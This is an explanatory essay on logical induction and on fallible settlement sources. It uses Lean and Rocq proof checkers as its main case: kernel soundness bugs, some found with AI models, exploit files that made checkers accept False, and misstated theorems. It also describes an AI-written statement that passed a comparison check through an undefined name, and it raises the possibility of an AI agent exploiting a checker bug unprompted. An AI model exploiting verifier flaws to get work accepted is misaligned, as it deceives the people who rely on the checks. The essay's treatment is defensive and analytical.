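# Fallible and Noisy Settlement of Beliefs Compared with an Infallible Proof Checker

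## How a logical inductor learns from a proof checker

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical and logical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a kind of betting market. Every statement has a price, programs trade at that price, and a proof checker (software that verifies formal proofs step by step) determines what the bets pay. A claim's settlement is the event that fixes what bets on it pay, and the settlement source is whatever produces the verdict, here the proof checker.

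The theory treats the proof checker's verdicts as final, but most beliefs have no such source to settle them. Experiments, human labellers and votes also settle beliefs, but they are sometimes wrong. How much of the theory carries over to these sources depends on which properties of the proof checker's verdicts each guarantee relies on.

A person can be unsure what a computer will print because the input is unknown, or because the program is known but nobody has had time to work out its result. The second kind is called logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory does not allow for it. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies that the digit is a 7, since a mathematical truth follows from anything, and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. The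 same argument applies to every mathematical truth, so a coherent reasoner must already be certain of all of them. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a situation where a standard weaker than coherence would be useful, in which a program can read another program's source code and has to judge whether the other will cooperate before it has found a proof either way.

### Prices and traders

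A market, in the technical sense, is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. A pricing gives every sentence of a formal language a rational number between 0 and 1. Pₙ(φ) = 0.75 means that on day n the reasoner gives the sentence φ a probability of 75%. It also means that on day n anyone may buy or sell, for 75 cents, a share that pays 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner acts as the market maker and must take the other side of every trade at the posted price, so somebody can make money from a badly chosen probability.

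A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one per day. The strategy for day n is a rule that takes the history of prices through day n and returns an order for some number of shares of each sentence, with negative numbers for sales. If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, an order to buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ costs 60 cents, and the trader's account records both the shares and the cash. At the market's prices, every trade has a net value of zero when it is made, so any profit has to come later, from a change in prices or from settlement.

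A trader's program must produce the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. It can therefore compute for longer on later days, but it cannot run exhaustive searches whose running time grows exponentially. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for mathematical convenience. A narrower class of traders would give an inductor that needs less computation but learns fewer patterns.

Strategies must also vary continuously with the prices, because some sentences refer to the market itself. For example, a sentence χ might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought χ at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price, the market maker could not find a price at which trading stops. A continuous strategy that buys at a low price and sells at a high one does neither at some price in between, and the market maker can post that price.

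### The deductive process and its plausible worlds

The settlement source of a logical inductor is a deductive process, which is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains everything the source has asserted by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a shared database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, calls the sentences in these sets "trusted statements". The definition requires the list to be computable, to be finite on each day and never to shrink, but it does not require the sentences to be true, so the trust comes from outside the mathematics.

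The theory uses worlds to value bets that have not yet settled. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects the logical connectives (for example, it makes "φ and ψ" true exactly when it makes both parts true) and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. A plausible world need not respect arithmetic. A world in which "1+1=2" is false stays plausible until the deductive process asserts that sentence, or asserts others from which it follows by the connectives alone. The definition is deliberately lenient because a computer can check whether a finite list of sentences is consistent under the connectives, but no program can determine for every theory whether it contains a contradiction.

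Now take all the holdings that a trader has built up by day n, cash included, and let each world that is plausible on day n put a value on them. Do this for every day and collect all the values in one set:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

Here Tᵢ is the trade of day i and W(…) is its value according to the world W. The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Levine's shorter version requires that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit.

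Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the definition with a market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents and a trader that buys one share every day. Suppose the deductive process first asserts the sentence on day 10. The trader's account then develops as follows, in dollars.

| After day | Cash spent | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
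| 9 | 4.50 | −4.50 | +4.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | +5.00 | +5.00 |
| 100 | 50.00 | +50.00 | +50.00 |

Up to day 9, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and all the shares are worth nothing there. The assertion on day 10 removes those worlds. From then on the trader gains 50 cents a day in every world that remains, having never risked more than $4.50, so it exploits the market. Without the assertion, the lowest plausible value would have kept falling by 50 cents a day, and the same purchases would not have counted as exploitation. The truth of 1+1=2 therefore affects the trader's profit only through the assertion.

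A verdict generally works by excluding worlds, so settlement can also work without a verdict on the sentence the trader bought. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but will never prove either part. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of 5 dollars. Once the process asserts "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least 10 dollars. The trader is at least 5 dollars ahead, although neither bet will ever pay out by itself.

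Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, and they construct one from three subroutines. Its existence is not obvious, because a single market must avoid being exploited by all these traders at once.

- MarketMaker takes a single trader's strategy for day n and finds prices at which that day's trades gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. It relies on Brouwer's fixed point theorem, by which a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point where it is. The map in question raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells. At a fixed point the trader buys only at 1 dollar and sells only at 0, so it cannot profit. A search through rational prices then gets close enough to that point.
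- Budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that its losses never exceed a budget of b dollars in any plausible world.
- TradingFirm adds up all efficiently computable traders, each with every possible budget, giving the k-th trader with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). The result is one large trader that exploits the market if any single trader does.

The algorithm sets MarketMaker against TradingFirm every day. MarketMaker limits the firm's gain to 1/2 dollar on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, so the firm's total gain stays below 1 dollar. As a result, no trader inside the firm can exploit the market either. Only the Budgeter uses the proof checker's verdicts, to check which worlds are still plausible. MarketMaker's limits hold in every world, plausible or not.

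### Three guarantees and what each takes from the verdicts

The theorems about how prices behave concern a deductive process for a theory Γ, such as Peano arithmetic, that eventually rules out exactly the worlds inconsistent with Γ. Garrabrant and colleagues assume throughout this part of their paper that Γ is consistent. Each proof shows that if the prices lacked the property in question, a particular trader would exploit the market, which would contradict the definition of a logical inductor.

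Convergence is the claim that for every sentence φ, the price Pₙ(φ) approaches a limit, written P∞(φ). If it did not, then for some price p and margin ε, the price would fall below p − ε infinitely often and rise above p + ε infinitely often. A trader could buy a share in each dip and sell it at the next peak, gaining at least 2ε per round. This plan fails if the trader's holdings can grow without limit. It might buy 10 shares during one long dip, 100 during the next and 1,000 during the one after, and its possible losses would be unlimited. In the full proof, the trader therefore always holds between zero and one share, and it buys gradually as the price falls, to satisfy the continuity rule. Its cash is then never less than −p plus ε/2 times the number of shares it has traded so far, and that number grows without end.

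All of this profit is cash from sales. The trader has at most one share left, and a share is worth at least zero in every world. The gain is therefore the same whatever the deductive process asserts about φ, even if it never asserts anything about it. Convergence requires only that the settlement source's assertions leave some world plausible, which the assumption of consistency guarantees.

Limit coherence means that the limiting prices form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with Γ. The logician Haim Gaifman proved that three conditions suffice for this. Every sentence that Γ proves must have limiting price 1, every sentence that Γ refutes must have limiting price 0, and if Γ proves that φ and ψ cannot both be true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" must be the sum of their limiting prices.

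Suppose that the limiting price of some theorem φ were lower than 1 − ε. From some day s onwards, the process has asserted enough to make φ true in every plausible world, and the price stays below 1 − ε. A trader that buys one share on each day after s pays less than 1 − ε for something worth 1 dollar in every plausible world, so after n days it is ahead by at least ε(n − s). The trader doesn't need to discover s, because s can be written into its program. For the sum condition, the trader exploits inconsistent prices between related sentences. Suppose φ and ψ can't both be true, and each costs 30 cents, but "φ or ψ" costs only 50. The trader sells one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 60 cents, buys one share of "φ or ψ" for 50, and keeps 10 cents, since the payouts cancel out in every plausible world.

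The argument here depends entirely on settlement, which happens before the trader's first purchase, so the trader takes no risk. It would profit in the same way from a false sentence that the process had asserted. The theorem therefore guarantees coherence with the process's assertions, which match the truth only if the process is sound, meaning that it asserts only true sentences.

Suppose a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, however hard they are to prove. By the provability induction theorem, Pₙ(φₙ), the price a logical inductor gives the nth theorem on day n, approaches 1 as n grows. For a sequence of refutable sentences, it approaches 0. A logical inductor therefore can't just keep each price at 0 until a proof turns up and then raise it to 1, although that strategy would eventually bring the price of every theorem to 1 without any foresight.

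Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a very slow program that always returns 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all inputs. The sentence "on input n the program returns 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down for any n. To prove it, the deductive process has to run the program on that input and may not finish until a much later day f(n). The price of the n-th sentence nevertheless comes close to 1 by day n, once n is large enough. The market also learns to price two new sentences correctly per day, because the even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences each form an efficient sequence of their own.

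The trader behind this result waits for a day a on which the price of φₐ is below 1 − ε, buys one share, and holds it until φₐ is true in every plausible world. Then it looks for the next underpriced member of the sequence. It gains at least ε each time and never has more than 1 dollar at stake, so if the market underpriced the sequence infinitely often, the trader's gains would be unbounded. The complete proof treats the result as a special case of a theorem on sequences with a stable frequency of truth. In that proof, the trader may spread its purchases over several sentences, as long as its unsettled shares never total more than one. Checking whether the process has settled a sentence can take too long for a polynomial-time program, so the trader counts a share as unsettled until a check of limited length has confirmed the verdict.

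This trader depends on the source far more heavily than the other two. It buys before the verdict, its money is tied up until the verdict arrives, and it needs infinitely many verdicts in its favour. The theorem holds however fast f(n) grows, so delay does no harm. But the trader would lose the price of the share if a verdict went against it.

### No computable bound on the speed

None of the three theorems bounds how long the market takes, and no computable function can give a general bound on how long a theorem's price takes to settle near 1. Suppose a computable function f gave a day f(φ, ε) for every sentence φ and margin ε, such that if φ is a theorem, its price stays above 1 − ε after that day. A program could then decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One search looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for an ε and a day later than f(φ, ε)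 on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or lower. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1 (a property of logical inductors called non-dogmatism), so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide theoremhood for a theory strong enough to describe computations, so there is no such f.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find a related limitation without using a market. They study functions that give probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and add up correctly over sentences that provably exclude each other. The limiting prices of a logical inductor over arithmetic form such a function. No such function is computable. The best ones are computable in the limit, which means that a procedure produces guesses that approach the right value, but no one can tell at any finite stage how close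 the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless for finite reasoners. They reject the comparison with large-sample statistics, where results also concern the long run, because statisticians can usually say how quickly the error shrinks as data accumulate.

Provability induction addresses part of this complaint. It guarantees accurate prices well before the proofs arrive, for whole families of sentences at once, which is more than a promise about the limit. But the guarantee holds only from some unknown day onwards, and the theorem puts no bound on that day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, and offer it as a standard for understanding more usable methods.

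The algorithm receives only a stream of assertions about numbered items, such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true", so the theory is less tied to mathematics than its vocabulary suggests. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the items could be the bits of a webcam image, and the algorithm would then learn to predict the camera's feed. A laboratory or a panel of human labellers could also supply the stream, and the algorithm would process their verdicts exactly as it processes theorems.

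Such sources can fail in four ways. A source errs at random when each verdict has some chance of being wrong, regardless of what the claim is about. It errs systematically when its mistakes depend on the content of the claim, as with a thermometer that reads two degrees high, so repeating the measurement doesn't correct the error. It is adversarially corrupted when someone chooses its wrong verdicts to mislead the learner. And it is open to influence when people who have bet on a claim can change the verdict, for example by voting on it.

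## How close real proof checkers come to being infallible

Proof assistants come closest to the infallible settlement source that a logical inductor assumes. With this software, people, and increasingly AI systems, write mathematics in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes Lean as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Others are Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and a new proof can cite any of them.

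### What the checker certifies

When Lean accepts a proof, it certifies only that one formal statement follows from certain axioms under the rules of Lean's logic, which is a narrower claim than that the theorem is true. The proof can come from a person, a search program or an AI system. Lean expands it into a fully explicit form, and a small program called the kernel checks that form. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), insists in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that soundness must not depend on any other component to avoid building a bad proof. *Requirements on the Use of Coq*, from the French security agency ANSSI, makes the same distinction for Coq. Users have to trust the kernel, and they should use extensions only in ways that cannot endanger consistency. As long as the kernel works, a faulty search program can waste a mathematician's time but cannot produce a false theorem.

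The rules themselves are about as safe as ordinary mathematics. Lean uses a type theory, a logic in which every expression has a type and a proof is an expression whose type is the statement it proves. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates a variant of this logic into standard set theory plus some extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

Errors can enter more easily through axioms, because any user can add one. Someone who adds "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom can derive anything from it, and the kernel will correctly accept that the conclusions follow. Lean therefore has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, and most of Mathlib needs at most three standard ones. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven small Lean files to test which checks catch which tricks. All seven compiled. One contained no trick, five appeared to prove that 2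 + 2 = 5, and one presented 1 as a prime number. The list of axioms exposed two of the tricks. A third had skipped the kernel, and replaying the compiled file through the kernel exposed it. The remaining three had changed the meaning of a definition or a type, and they passed every automated check, including one by a separate kernel, so only a person reading the definitions could catch them.

The list of axioms can be incomplete. Rocq lets a user switch off the check on universes, the levels of types that block paradoxes such as the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. VulnCheck, a security company, describes a case where Rocq loses the record that the check was switched off, so a proof of a contradiction appears to rest on no assumptions. Rocq's standalone checker does reject the compiled file.

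### Bugs in kernels and in the software around them

Kernels are programs, so they can have bugs. The developers of Coq keep a public list of critical bugs going back to version 8.0. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that very few soundness bugs were found in Lean for many years. That changed in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's file exploited a bug in Lean's kernel instead of disproving the conjecture. Lean lets users define a type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. For some nested definitions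 of this kind, the kernel builds an auxiliary type, and it dropped certain parameters from that type before checking them. An invalid expression in one of those parameters made the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true and implies every other statement. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False on July 28, and de Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after the report. Ordinary users were very unlikely to hit the bug by accident, because the front end through which people normally write definitions catches the invalid expression. An exploit has to send its definition directly to the kernel.

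A week before, Patrick Hulin had used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find another way to prove False. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), this one required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in more direct ways. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used a specialised cybersecurity model to find several more mistakes in the kernel. The notes for the August release from Lean (2026) list fixes for five soundness bugs and one possible one. Two of the five also affected comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

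Another bug came from hashes, short numerical fingerprints of expressions that Lean's kernel uses to save time. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records a proof of False in which colliding hashes made the kernel accept a comparison that should have failed. The developers replaced the faulty cache. Rocq had a bug in its guard checker, which ensures that recursive definitions terminate. Without that restriction, a circular proof could establish anything. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72703* dates the bug to Coq 8.20 and the fix to Rocq 9.2.0, so the bug lasted several releases.

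A checker also relies on a compiler, a runtime system and a physical machine. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean 4.33.1 marked as a checked proof of Fermat's theorem. The kernel's logic was sound, but a low-level function that extracts parts of text strings had a fault, which affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1.

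### Checking again with a different kernel

A second kernel helps if it has different bugs from the first. Lean can export a proof as a plain file, which anyone can check with other kernels. One is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. It caught all the mistakes Selsam found. It also rejects the hash exploit, which the affected official kernels accepted again when they replayed the exported proof.

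Kumar's Collatz file shows the limits of this method. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, because that version had a separate bug. The official kernel failed to check one expression, and the file used an expression there that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. An honest proof would be very unlikely to trigger both bugs this way, but an attacker can arrange it. De Moura still considers independent checking sound, provided that users keep every kernel up to date. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its programmer had ported that part of the code. Extra kernels therefore add less protection if they share code.

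Since October 2026 Lean has included four additional kernels, and a single command runs them all. One of these, con-leche, was written by Claude under Breitner's supervision and comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False unless set theory is inconsistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, points out that the compiler and runtime could still introduce errors. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, since a bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to recur in Rust's, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. There is also a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, which might cause an ordinary build to return a wrong answer.

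The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof of consistency, so there is some circularity here. The verification of Milawa, an older and much simpler system, extends further down, to machine code. *Verification of Milawa down to Machine Code* (Myreen, 2019) describes a kernel of about 2,000 lines that runs on a Lisp system of about 7,000 processor instructions, with a proof that connects the logic to those instructions. Even such a proof assumes that the processor behaves as specified.

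### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

None of these kernels can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Sometimes the problem is only in how the software displays the statement. Freek Wiedijk calls a system Pollack-inconsistent if it can print a theorem in a form that gives a different theorem when typed back in. Suppose a user defines X as 0, proves that X = 0, then removes the definition and defines X as 1. The old theorem is still valid for the old X, but the system now displays both X = 0 and X = 1. *Stateless HOL* (2011) describes apparent contradictions of this kind in an experimental version of HOL Light, and suggests printing theorems about removed definitions as "obsolete theorem". The standard version was already Pollack-inconsistent for other reasons. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) deals with a subtler case, in which the printed form omits type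 information and Isabelle reads it back as a more general expression.

More often the author has written the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. The definition compiles, but nobody will be able to prove the statement, and the failed attempts may lead someone to the mistake. If a misstatement is true, because it's easier than the intended theorem or concerns something else, it can be proved without anyone noticing the mistake.

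Automated comparison can also miss a misstatement. In an example from *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025), the task was to state that the polynomial x⁴ + 4x³ + 6x² + 2x + 1 does not factor. An AI system wrote an undefined name, "wilsons_poly", in place of the polynomial. Lean treated the name as a variable, so the statement became a claim about every polynomial. It still passed a test that compared it with the correct statement, because Lean filled in the variable with the polynomial from the correct version.

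In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 theorems. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of these did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For one paper, on a conjecture about multiplicities that had been open since 1960, the Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries. The checker made no mistake here, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the whole paper would be mistaken. The time needed to check whether code states the intended theorem varies greatly. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. A statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena regards the existence of a proof as the best evidence that the classification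 is stated correctly, presumably because an error in defining one of the groups would probably have made the statement false.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, which a faithful translation into a formal language requires, is harder in general than any problem at a fixed level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems. They also argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not match the written proof. Such a mismatch would mean that checking the Lean code does not verify the written argument, but it would not cast doubt on the formal theorem, which has its own proof. The uncomputability result rules out a general method for all texts, but a mathematician who wants to settle a bet has to understand only one statement.

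### The Riemann hypothesis, checked in a day

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how machines and people can divide this work. The hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, lie on a single line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made the proof with Claude and released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, more than any person could read in a day. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

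Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, which belongs to Mathlib, before the proof appeared. Volunteers put it in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export file. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and that Mathlib's files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. The compilation used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the faulty string function. But nanoda and con-leche also accepted the complete exported proof, and because the export was an inert file, malicious code in the source could not interfere with them.

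The release also contained theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Alpöge wrote the statements of these theorems for the release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them clause by clause. Two of them require a zero's real part to be strictly greater than 0. With "greater than or equal to" they would be false, since some L-functions have zeros whose real part is exactly 0. A reader has to know the mathematics to see that the strict inequality is correct and does not exclude a difficult case.

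### How these errors differ from those of an experiment

A kernel bug is a systematic error, so the same kernel will accept the same bad proof every time. Such errors are rare because almost all the known ways to trigger one in Lean require somebody to deliberately construct a strange input. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had asked it to, but he took the possibility seriously enough to build con-leche.

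A formal proof also preserves all the evidence behind a verdict, in a file that anyone can copy exactly and submit to another kernel. Repeating a laboratory experiment, by contrast, requires new samples and working instruments, and a different result may reflect a difference in conditions. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one is faulty, and programmers can trace the disagreement to a particular step. After fixing the fault, they can recheck every stored proof and identify any theorem whose proof no longer passes. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. However, one development already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura acknowledges that the current approach to external checking does not scale to that size.

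Misstated theorems need a different repair, because every kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Such a proof still settles the formal sentence correctly, and that sentence is what a logical inductor's market prices. The error comes from a person reading the price as the probability of the intended theorem. A kernel bug is more dangerous to the market, since a single accepted proof of False would leave it with no plausible world. Repairing the kernel would not undo this, because a deductive process can never withdraw a sentence. Someone would have to restart the inductor with a corrected list of sentences.

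## Settling the claim or settling the report

A deductive process can never withdraw a sentence, so the safest approach is to have it assert only sentences that will stay true. For example, "The trial team reported that the drug works" stays true even if the team was wrong and the drug doesn't work. The standard way to handle a fallible source is to settle bets on what it reported and leave the claim itself unsettled.

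A report sentence records that a source gave a certain verdict, usually on a certain date. Let c be the claim that the drug works and r the report sentence for the trial. Under the repair, the deductive process asserts r or "not r" when the team publishes, but never asserts c or "not c".

The repair also removes the danger of contradiction. If a second team found that the drug doesn't work, a process that asserted both verdicts as claims would contain c and "not c", and no plausible world would remain. The reports of the two verdicts are compatible, because each team did publish its verdict. The same holds for a faulty proof checker. "The July version of Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's file" stayed true after the developers fixed the kernel, so nobody would have to restart an inductor that had learned it.

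### What the inductor learns about reports

The guarantees of convergence, limit coherence and provability induction depend on the sentences the process outputs, so they hold for reports as well as theorems. If a program can list assays that will all be reported positive, the price on day n of "assay n will be reported positive" approaches 1 as n grows, even if the laboratory gets to assay n much later than day n.

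Most series of reports are less regular. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of them is true in the long run and no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can select a subsequence with a different frequency. On such a sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. If 30% of assays come back positive and nobody can efficiently predict which, the price of a positive report approaches 30 cents. With the same rate of positive reports, the price would be the same whether 10% or 50% of the samples contained the substance.

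A theorem about bias can also apply to reports. Suppose an efficient rule uses the day and the prices to select infinitely many sentences, and a polynomial-time program can find out how each bet ended before the next price is due. Then the average gap between price and outcome on those sentences approaches 0. A laboratory that publishes each batch before starting the next provides this kind of feedback. With slower feedback, the average gap is guaranteed only to come arbitrarily close to 0 again and again.

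The theorems on pseudorandom sequences and on bias apply only to decidable sentences, meaning those that the theory eventually proves or refutes. Report sentences are decidable under the repair, but the claims behind them usually aren't. An inductor can therefore be well calibrated about what a laboratory will publish, but these theorems don't cover its prices for the claims themselves. Traders also profit from knowing the source's faults. If a thermometer reads two degrees high, a trader makes money by predicting that reading instead of the true temperature.

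The webcam whose feed an inductor could learn to predict is a simple example of such a source. Garrabrant and colleagues add that some of the basic statements could describe the webcam image and others could describe mathematics, so a single inductor would learn about both. They leave developing this idea to later work.

"Logical Induction" proves a result about how well an inductor can predict bits that its theory doesn't mention. It compares the limiting prices with the universal semimeasure, an ideal predictor that considers every program that might have generated the data and gives shorter programs more weight. There is a positive constant C such that, for every finite string of bits, the limiting price is greater than C times the weight that the ideal predictor gives the string. Suppose someone predicts each bit of a feed by conditioning these prices on the bits so far, and scores the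 predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Their total loss is then less than the ideal predictor's loss plus log₂(1/C) bits, however long the feed runs. Nobody can compute the limiting prices exactly, so this result is also about an ideal.

The inductor can learn to predict a camera's feed without learning more about the scene. Suppose a webcam overlooks a street and someone tapes a photograph of the street in front of the lens. The inductor will soon predict every pixel almost perfectly, but its probabilities for sentences about the traffic may be no better than before.

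The webcam also raises a technical problem, because a deductive process has to be computable and a feed from the physical world may not be. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one could construct an inductor that receives a random bit every day, but don't work out the details. The algorithm could run on such a feed, since on day n it needs only the assertions made by that day. The theorems would need more care, because several of the traders in their proofs run the deductive process to determine which bets have settled. With an outside feed, those traders would have to read the record instead.

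### The price of a claim that never settles

Under the repair, a share of c may never pay out. Its price still converges, because convergence doesn't depend on a verdict about c. The prices are also coherent in the limit, so those of c and "not c" add up to 1, and a share of "the drug works in adults and children" costs no more than a share of "the drug works in adults".

The price of c can't settle at 0 or 1 either, as long as the process's assertions leave both possibilities open. A trader with one dollar can buy a share of c when the price falls below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on, without ever spending more than its dollar. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect more and more shares, and their value would grow without limit in the plausible worlds where c is true. That would count as exploitation, even though no share ever pays. A similar trader stops the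 price from going to 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give a lower bound for the limiting price that depends on the sentence's complexity. For any sentence that the theory doesn't refute, the limit is at least C·2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is again a constant. Ten more bits of complexity lower this bound by a factor of 1,024. If the theory doesn't prove the sentence, the limit is also below 1 by at least the same amount, C·2^(−κ). For most claims, these bounds allow almost any limit between 0 and 1.

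The reports don't have to narrow that range either. Suppose the process never asserts anything that mentions c, and some logical inductor's price for c settles at 70 cents. Define a second market that prices each sentence by replacing c with "not c" and looking up the result in the first market. Both markets give the same price to every sentence about reports alone, but the price of c settles at 30 cents in the second.

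The second market is also a logical inductor. If a trader could exploit it, another trader could exploit the first market by making the same trades with c and "not c" swapped. Changing the truth value of c turns one plausible world into another, so both traders would have the same range of possible profits. No report will ever be a reason to prefer one market over the other.

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct does arrive at a particular price. Apart from coherence, that price depends on the starting weights the algorithm gives its traders and on which of several possible sets of stable prices its search happens to find, neither of which has anything to do with the drug.

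### An assumed link between report and claim

Reports bear on claims only if the process asserts something that connects them. Let i be the sentence "the instrument works in this trial", meaning that it functions in a way that guarantees a correct verdict. A broken instrument can still give the right verdict by luck. The process can safely assert the link "if i, then r and c are both true or both false", because this follows from the definition of i. The price of i then reflects all the doubt about the instrument.

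The link limits the price of c even before the trial ends. If a true sentence counts as 1 and a false one as 0, c is worth at least i + r − 1 and at most r + 1 − i in every world that respects the link. So if i costs 90 cents and r costs 60, the price of c must be between 50 and 70 cents. For a single trial, the inductor's prices satisfy these bounds in the limit, because the limiting prices are coherent. For a series of trials whose links a program can write down efficiently, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's prices for the nth trial come to satisfy such inequalities by day n, however late the verdicts arrive.

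Now suppose the team reports success, so the process asserts r. The link excludes every world in which the instrument works and the claim is false. If i still costs 90 cents but c costs only 80, a trader can buy a share of c, sell a share of i and keep 10 cents. The trade has the following values, in dollars, in the three remaining worlds.

| Instrument works | Claim is true | Cash kept | Share of c bought | Share of i sold | Total |
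|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +0.10 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.10 |
| No | Yes | +0.10 | +1.00 | 0 | +1.10 |
| No | No | +0.10 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |

The trader gains at least 10 cents in every case and could repeat the trade every day. In the limit, c must therefore cost at least as much as i, even if neither ever settles.

This makes the price of i crucial, and the report itself can change it. Suppose that before the trial i costs 90 cents and c costs 1 cent, that the two are independent, and that a broken instrument reports success half the time whether or not c is true. Given a reported success, the probability of i falls from 90% to about 15% and the probability of c rises from 1% to about 16%, so the report is mostly evidence against the instrument. Conditioning is legitimate because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's prices conditional on a new sentence form a logical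 inductor for the theory with that sentence added. But the calculation needs an error rate for the broken instrument, which the link doesn't supply.

A second instrument can add a constraint that doesn't depend on such a rate. If one instrument reports success and another reports failure for the same claim, they can't both have worked, so the prices of "the first works" and "the second works" must total at most $1. If each cost 70 cents, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.40 and never owe more than $1. The same reasoning applies to two kernels that disagree about a proof. Agreement between instruments imposes no such limit, because two instruments with the same fault also agree.

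### Whether data are ever simply given

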